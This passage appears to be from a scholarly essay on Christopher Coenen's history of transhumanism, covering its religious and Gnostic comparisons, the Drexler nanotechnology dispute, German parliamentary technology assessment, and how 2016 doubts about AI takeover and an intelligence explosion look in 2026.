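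### Progress and the last things

For the religious side of his argument, Coenen turned to the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), Blumenberg rejected Karl Löwith's thesis that the modern belief in progress is Christian salvation history in secular form. He argued that the idea of progress arose independently, from experience in limited fields such as astronomy, where each generation could build on the observations of the last. But Christianity had left behind questions about the meaning and end of history, and people expected the new idea to answer those too. Progress could not answer them as a rational idea, and it turned into "a faith encompassing the future".

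Coenen describes transhumanism as a symptom of this overstretching and as an attempt to end it. The symptom is clear in Reade, who called the extinction of disease and sin a "Sacred Cause". Bernal is an example of the attempt to end it. He thought that science could already imagine how to fulfil the main promises of Christianity, including immortality. In Coenen's reading, this settled the old questions about the last things, and progress could continue beyond them.

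Bernal partly anticipated this reading. He wrote that even the least religious people keep the idea of some superhuman event that will bring the universe to perfection or destruction. He thought it was new that people had begun to see the future "as a function of our own action". This supports Coenen's reading better than any similarity of imagery, because one of the founders himself says he is taking over a religious expectation and changing who is responsible for it.

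Coenen also compares transhumanists to the Gnostics, religious thinkers of late antiquity who believed that the body imprisons something divine in human beings, and that the Earth is a larger prison around it. Transhumanists want to escape both. A manifesto from the early 2000s lists "our confinement to the planet earth" among the conditions that technology could change, along with ageing and suffering. Coenen means the comparison partly as a compliment. He admires Wells and Bernal much as the writer Jorge Luis Borges admired the Gnostics, though he finds Ray Kurzweil, the best-known transhumanist of recent decades, dull. Penev, in *To a Possible Technological Gnosis*, also finds Gnostic motifs in transhumanist writers and relates them to the modern project of mastering nature.

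Coenen, however, points to several clear differences. Transhumanists want to fulfil the promises of religion in this world and by their own efforts. The early transhumanists were also practical people who campaigned for research funding and popular science. In Werkleitz's *Kern des Transhumanismus*, an interview evidently with Coenen, the speaker adds that transhumanists differ from older seekers of perfection because they always expect something beyond the most distant stage they can imagine.

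These differences make the comparison doubtful. Gnostics wanted to leave the material universe, while Haldane hoped for "complete conscious control of every atom" in it. Blumenberg understood the modern age as an *overcoming* of Gnosticism, in which people who could no longer trust that the world was made for them took charge of it. By that standard, Haldane is very far from Gnosticism. Coenen's two comparisons are therefore hard to reconcile, and the one with Blumenberg's overstretched progress explains more.

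### What the ancestry proves

None of this shows that the forecasts are wrong. Hauskeller notes that the alchemists' search for gold and eternal life helped to advance chemistry and medicine. Doctors have long been able to perform the first step of Haldane's ectogenesis, fertilisation outside the body. Reade's religious language has no bearing on whether anyone will ever upload a mind, which depends on brains and computers.

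The same goes for the visions' imperial past. Reade presented British imperialism as a step towards a human empire over nature, and Coenen calls early transhumanism a project of "an empire to end all (political) empires". But he credits Haldane and Bernal with removing the racism from the vision, and both men spent years supporting science in colonies and former colonies. If the same vision could serve imperialists, communists and today's digital capitalists, as Coenen says, we can infer little about its present use from its imperial origins.

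Critics of transhumanism have predecessors too. Huxley and C. S. Lewis wrote against Wells and Haldane, and Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* still influences conservative bioethicists. *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities* (Andler, Barthelmé et al. 2008), a report that Coenen co-wrote, describes posthumanism as a "hostile brother" of its dystopian critique and cites his 2007 chapter for the idea. If tracing posthumanism's origins were enough to refute it, the same would be true of the critique. Blumenberg wrote his book against this kind of argument, so Coenen could hardly use it while relying on him, and he mostly doesn't. In the Werkleitz interview, the speaker even calls Pope Benedict XVI reactionary for condemning the scientific hope of defeating death as part of a line that runs from Bacon through the French Revolution to the Bolsheviks.

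The history does undermine one argument for the visions, that so many engineers expect uploading or immortality because science has come close to them. People had much the same hopes before there were computers, so the hopes are not much of a sign that the technology is near. Hauskeller makes a similar point when he writes that the ambitions came first and kept people looking for the means.

But he mainly criticizes the claim that a posthuman future would be good. Advocates of radical enhancement describe this future in glowing terms, although nobody knows what it would be like, and use the descriptions in place of arguments. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, for example, once set aside the precautionary principle because the possible benefits of enhancement seemed comparable to the almost infinite harms that opponents feared, though he later changed his mind. The descriptions also make the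 present look worse than it is. Bostrom promises music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, which makes Mozart seem worse even though nobody has heard the promised music. This is a good objection to the arguments Hauskeller quotes, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a drug for failing memory and promises no paradise.

Some transhumanists accept the word "utopia". Bostrom titled an essay "Letter from Utopia" and signed it as the reader's "possible future self". They are more likely to resist the comparison with religion, since they claim to argue from reason and science. But Max More, an influential transhumanist philosopher, wrote that to stop now would be "a betrayal of the dynamic inherent in life and consciousness". Biologists know of no dynamic that anyone could betray. More's sentence assumes that life has a purpose, which is the kind of belief that Coenen and Hauskeller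 say is hidden behind the science.

Coenen's term "ersatzreligion", a substitute religion, can apply even to Haldane and Bernal, who often attacked Christianity, if a religion is whatever gives people a purpose and an answer to death. But communism might also count under that definition, and both men were already communists. The label is more informative where the ideas themselves resemble religious ones, as with Reade's end of sin or Bernal's immortal compound minds. It also suits Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion who presumably noticed the resemblance.

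Coenen concedes that not all transhumanists share all of the movement's goals, and that many people who experiment with implants in their own bodies have no interest in humanity's cosmic destiny. Some of them follow the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who criticizes the belief in progress. Contempt for the body is far from universal even among committed transhumanists. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering by changing its biological basis, and his promise of more beautiful music, deeper love and better sex is much closer to Cockaigne, the mythical land of plenty, than to the Gnostics' rejection of the body.

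Coenen ends his history with his own proposal. He follows the Frankfurt School of social theorists in calling the fearful obsession with self-preservation anachronistic, and he joins the disability activist Gregor Wolbring in suggesting that people stop judging one another by their abilities. The proposal is attractive but needs its own defence, because someone can find Bernal's cylinders absurd and still want a much longer life and good hearing.

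## How far the visions shaped nanotechnology and AI policy

Coenen claims that the visions influenced research policy as well as books and films. His main example, nanofuturism, predates the NBIC initiative. It is the expectation that molecular machines will bring abundance or catastrophe. In 2014 Coenen called it the most important instance of transhumanism's political relevance because of its part in the rise of nanotechnology. The main factual dispute about his work is how much influence the visions had, and the answer differs for nanotechnology, the convergence programmes and AI.

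### Drexler and the officials who disowned him

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology", mainly through his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecule-sized robots that would copy themselves and build almost anything from common materials, without human labour or damage to the environment. Influenced by his mentor Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, Drexler expected such machines to think, and he forecast that from around 2040 nanomedicine would let people live indefinitely. He also described a "grey goo" scenario, in which self-copying robots get out of control and destroy everything.

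In his June 2004 article *Nanofuturismus*, Coenen wrote that these ideas had some influence on the US government's plans for nanotechnology in the 1990s, before the National Nanotechnology Initiative began. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, the philosopher Armin Grunwald, director of ITAS, goes further and reads the initiative's slogan, "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", as a direct reference to Drexler. The slogan shows that officials borrowed Drexler's imagery, but not that they funded attempts to build his robots.

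In April 2000 Bill Joy published the essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in the magazine *Wired*. He took his material from Drexler and Ray Kurzweil but stressed the frightening parts. He warned that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology might allow humanity to abolish itself. Newspapers discussed the essay widely, and in Germany the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* gave it particular attention. Supporters of nanotechnology now had reason to fear a moratorium or the public resistance that other technologies had met.

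The field then got rid of Drexler, in what Coenen calls an "exorcism". In late 2003 the journal *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a debate between him and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who thought his molecular machines impossible. Smalley worried that many students believed in grey goo, and portrayed Drexler as a man who frightens children. At about the same time, the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research. An earlier version from the House of Representatives had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's idea, was feasible. The final version replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", which made the study pointless, since nobody doubted that molecules can assemble themselves. A representative of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, was pleased that politicians were not taking Drexler seriously. But the law also called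 for a study of responsible development, which was to consider Drexler's disaster scenario, in which self-replicating machines escape into nature.

Coenen thought it paradoxical that leading figures of the NBIC initiative condemned Drexler while promoting transhumanist ideas themselves and, in Bainbridge's case, the transhumanist movement as well. The likely explanation is that people now associated Drexler with grey goo, which threatened funding, whereas the promise of better memories and longer lives attracted it. Coenen found that official visions shared Drexler's hopes for worldwide abundance, an end to pollution and a much longer life, and could not be neatly separated from his. He quoted Nordmann's remark that a field which uses visions to obtain money "invites the company of visionaries".

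### A chapter of their own

TAB began its study of nanotechnology for the Bundestag in 2001, in the middle of this quarrel. Its director, Herbert Paschen, decided to give the visions of Drexler and the transhumanists their own chapter and to keep them out of the chapters on the state of research and its applications. The chapter on opportunities and risks could discuss their implications. Coenen, who worked on the study, later described this as "boundary work", the sociologists' term for how scientists separate science from what they want to keep out of it. He admitted that the arrangement also gave the visions quite a lot of room.

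The team recommended studies of whether Drexler's ideas could work, and surveys of how far they had influenced the German public. Coenen was concerned that if the explanation in the feasibility studies was hard to follow, people might remember only that scientists were seriously discussing Drexler. The team also warned that focusing too much on Drexler and Joy could lead readers to overlook the equally far-reaching visions of "respectable" people in the NBIC initiative.

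The Bundestag debated the study on 6 May 2004. The governing Social Democrats and Greens wanted the government's public information on nanotechnology to include criticism of futuristic visions of both salvation and horror. Members of the opposition worried that the horror visions could endanger the technology. A survey in Britain that year found that such visions had hardly affected the public's idea of nanotechnology, so there was little reason to worry if Germans resembled the British. All parties tended to be more enthusiastic about the field than TAB was. Coenen later complained that people in debates about new technology generally guard against irrational hostility to progress but not against ideologies of salvation.

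The study also helped to develop vision assessment, a method that Grunwald and others had introduced shortly before. Drawing on Augustine, Grunwald argues that visions of the future exist only in the present, where people make them out of current knowledge, values and guesses. An assessor can therefore ask who made a vision, for what purpose, which parts of it rest on knowledge, and how it affects present decisions, even though nobody can yet check a prediction about 2045. Coenen wanted to add methods from media research, philosophy and psychology, because he found the visions full of myths such as the golem and the golden age. He hoped to disenchant the visions, but warned against too much zeal, since revolutionary theories have often started as visions too. He later wrote that technology assessment partly "had to re-invent itself" in the process, which puts its practitioners among the people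 the visions most clearly influenced.

### What the researchers were doing

The most systematic evidence on convergence comes from CONTECS, a project the European Commission funded from 2006 to 2008. Andler and colleagues, including Coenen, analysed policy documents, interviewed researchers and leading figures of the American and European programmes, and discussed the results at expert workshops. They concluded that the NBIC initiative had served mainly to argue for more nanotechnology funding and had produced visions rather than genuine roadmaps. Their interviews in the United States suggested that people there had not taken the grand visions at face value. The country had never had a national debate on convergence, though Europeans often assumed it had.

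The team also tried to find out whether the idea of convergence came from scientists or from research planners. They collected more than 100 fields in which the American and European documents expected convergence, and sorted them into eight areas, including brain enhancement, synthetic biology, sensors and robots. They then consulted experts and review articles to estimate how far the visions were from current research. They reasoned that an idea that grew out of laboratory work should be fairly close to it, while a large gap would point to planners. They found a considerable gap in all eight areas, with the widest in synthetic biology and in the enhancement of brain and body. None of the neuroscience and biomedical projects they looked at named enhancement as an explicit goal.

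This test is better evidence of where the idea came from than of its effects, since a remote goal can still guide research. Other findings bear more directly on the effects. Scientists in the relevant fields did not use the term "converging technologies", and some had never heard of it. In his background paper for TAB, Coenen reported that the term appeared in some grant proposals and at scientific conferences but was far more common in ethics and social science. Meanwhile, publications in the areas where the four fields overlap had clearly increased over ten years, so researchers were combining the fields even though they mostly did not use the term.

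Andler and colleagues did find exceptions: some researchers voiced insincere support for the visions to secure funding, and some cognitive scientists thought personal enhancement was a realistic and worthwhile goal.

The European Union took up the label most eagerly, announcing a series of projects on "converging sciences and technologies" in its Seventh Framework Programme, its main research budget from 2007. Most of these were within nanotechnology, and the EU left out most work on enhancement. In TAB's *Schöne neue Leistungssteigerungsgesellschaft* (2008), Coenen reported that the responsible unit of the Commission had repeatedly ruled out funding enhancement projects, now or in future. A code of conduct of February 2008 included a fairly narrow ban, under which research organisations were not to pursue non-therapeutic enhancement that leads to addiction, or nanotechnology meant solely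 for illicit enhancement of the body. EU money also supported work on "cyborg" technology, such as a robotic third arm controlled by brain signals.

The best case for a direct influence on research is DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for unconventional projects, which supported the NBIC initiative. It funded work on soldiers who could cope with lack of sleep and extreme temperatures, and on closer links between people and machines. After political criticism in the middle of the decade, it began to emphasise the benefits for wounded veterans, but according to TAB the projects and their immediate aims stayed essentially the same. This shows that an agency can drop a vision from its public statements and keep the research, but not that transhumanists inspired the research. Armies wanted soldiers who could stay awake long before the NBIC initiative, and pilots took amphetamines in the Second World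 War.

Grunwald sees a stronger influence. He writes that the NBIC visions quickly interested policymakers and funders and had a "heavy influence" on funding decisions. His sources for the policymakers' interest are Nordmann and a study led by Coenen, so this is not independent support for Coenen's thesis. His most vivid example of a failed vision with real consequences is that of almost endless nuclear energy, which led to the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar in Germany. The reactor cost about seven billion marks and never went into operation. But at Kalkar the state paid for the technology that the vision promised, whereas the money for convergence went mainly to nanotechnology. The visions helped win support for this research, but there is only weak evidence that the enhancement visions changed much of what laboratories did with the money.

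### A phantom discussion

The visions' influence on ethics is much easier to see. Andler and colleagues found that much of the ethical debate dealt with technologies that were a long way off, if they could be built at all. Coenen, Gammel and colleagues noted in 2010 that radical visions increasingly dominated discussions of enhancement. Coenen likened the debate to a phantom discussion. The dream of living forever as a pattern of information, which he called outlandish, had moved to the centre of discussions among ethicists and research officials.

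Nordmann objected to this kind of ethics in a 2007 article, "If and Then". An argument of this kind starts with an "if", such as the possibility that implants will one day multiply human intelligence, and continues with a "then", that society must urgently decide who should get them. This treats a mere possibility as a present problem. The debate makes the vision seem more credible and takes up time and money that ethicists could spend on existing technology.

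Coenen knew that discussing the visions might make the frightening ones more popular and distract from more urgent problems, as the 2003 TAB study acknowledged. In *Nanofuturismus*, he answered that the visions were already present in politics and popular culture and would not go away if scholars ignored them. He argued that anyone who wanted realistic goals for nanotechnology first had to work through the unrealistic ones. Grunwald adds that even a vision with no factual basis can influence opinion and political decisions, and calls the proposal to ignore such visions misleading.

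These answers justify research *about* visions, such as asking who promotes uploading and who pays for it, but not a debate on the rights of uploaded people, which was Nordmann's main target. In practice, the two are hard to separate. In *Transhumanismus und Neuroenhancement*, Kastenhofer and Torgersen considered it unclear how technology assessors can refer to such visions in their projects without unintended effects. TAB tried to do so by giving the visions a separate chapter, which made them more visible.

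### From nanotechnology to the technology companies

By 2014 Coenen was looking at the computer industry. He described Kurzweil as a key player in Google's work on AI and wrote that the company's activities in AI, robotics, longevity research and human-machine links gave the impression of "an unequivocally transhumanist agenda". He quoted Google founder Larry Page, who expected that people would eventually have an implant that tells them the answer when they think about a fact. He also mentioned that Peter Thiel, who made a fortune with PayPal, supported transhumanists financially and in other ways, and that Intel had titled its 2008 developer conference "Countdown to the Singularity". The singularity is Kurzweil's name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation.

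Coenen took these examples from press reports, interviews and a book on Google. They show that transhumanist ideas had powerful supporters. They are weaker evidence that those ideas shaped what the companies did, because a search company has ordinary commercial reasons to invest in AI and robots. Page's implant is at least a transhumanist idea. The other founder, Sergey Brin, said only that machines would someday reason and think better than people, which one can believe without wanting to leave the human body behind.

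Two years later, Kehl and Coenen (2016) wrote *Technologien und Visionen der Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung* for the Bundestag, on the blurring of the boundary between humans and machines. They found the same pattern as in the nanotechnology debate, in which small circles of well-known scientists, engineers, authors and industrialists set the topics. The idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster, went back to the mathematician Irving J. Good in the 1960s. But leaders of the internet industry, such as Elon Musk, were now taking part in the debate themselves and giving more money to research on such visions and to transhumanist activists. Kehl and Coenen thought that even the prominent people who warned of conscious machines were advertising a technology that did not exist. They advised politicians neither to ignore the discussion nor to assume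 that a topic is urgent because rich and famous people raise it.

In *Transhumanism*, a short conference paper, Coenen (2017) asked whether the worldview offers a progressive vision of the future or is "liberal capitalism's last ideological resort", competing with nationalist and religious ideologies. He left the question open and suggested judging each version of transhumanism by the kind of society it belongs to, since Bernal's was socialist. His 2021 essay on transhumanism is subtitled "The Military–Industrial Complex and the Transhumanist Temptation", and a German essay he published in 2017 has almost the same subtitle.

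His more recent work on the topic consists largely of lectures. ITAS lists one in Hong Kong in May 2025 on "TESCREAL, Religion and the Question of Gnosticism". TESCREAL is an acronym critics use for transhumanism and six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. A lecture in Karlsruhe that November was about the recent "production of ideology" by transhumanist-minded oligarchs, and others in 2025 covered right-wing libertarianism and non-human superintelligence. Only the titles of these lectures are known, so it is unclear what he argued in them.

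Very little of this work examines AI policy documents. The 2014 article is about companies and their founders, and the 2017 paper is about ideology. The 2016 report has chapters on visions, neurotechnology and robotics but none on AI policy. For nanotechnology, Coenen could compare versions of a law, follow a parliamentary debate and read funding programmes, but he has published no comparable study of an AI law or a national AI strategy. His claim that transhumanism matters in the AI industry is well supported, but it is still unclear whether transhumanism has shaped what governments do about AI.

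### The doubts of 2016 and the machines of 2026

Kehl and Coenen judged the prospect of an AI takeover "negligible" for the time being. They acknowledged impressive successes in machine learning, but wrote that the resulting software did not behave intelligently or autonomously in the human sense. They also wrote that it was completely unclear whether anyone could build a "strong" AI with a body. In the English summary, *Technologies and visions of the blurring of boundaries between humans and machines* (2016), they considered an intelligence explosion unlikely "in the foreseeable future".

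Ten years later, the part about machine intelligence looks badly out of date. AI models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, so Good's self-improving machines are much closer than they seemed in 2016.

Kehl and Coenen thought a takeover was remote because engineers were struggling to combine perception, planning and movement in service robots. They went wrong partly because they looked at robots, while the great advances since then have come from software that doesn't need a body.

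Their doubts about the brain have held up much better. They pointed out that electrodes implanted in the brain usually stopped working after a few weeks because the body encapsulated them, and that signals recorded from outside the skull were noisy. Engineers have kept working on both problems, but nobody has moved a human mind into a computer or joined people into a single consciousness. Progress in AI doesn't show that either is near, because a model that learns from huge amounts of text and other data can become very capable without anyone understanding how a brain produces a person. The NBIC programme expected intelligence to advance through the merger of four sciences, but most of the advance came from computing, with some help from ideas about neurons and from chips with nanoscale parts.

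Kehl and Coenen also complained that talk of cyborgs and superintelligence distracted from pressing questions about autonomous machines, above all who is responsible when a machine acts. That question has become more urgent now that AI agents can do a day's work on their own. But the complaint depended on superintelligence being remote, which is much harder to assume today than in 2016.
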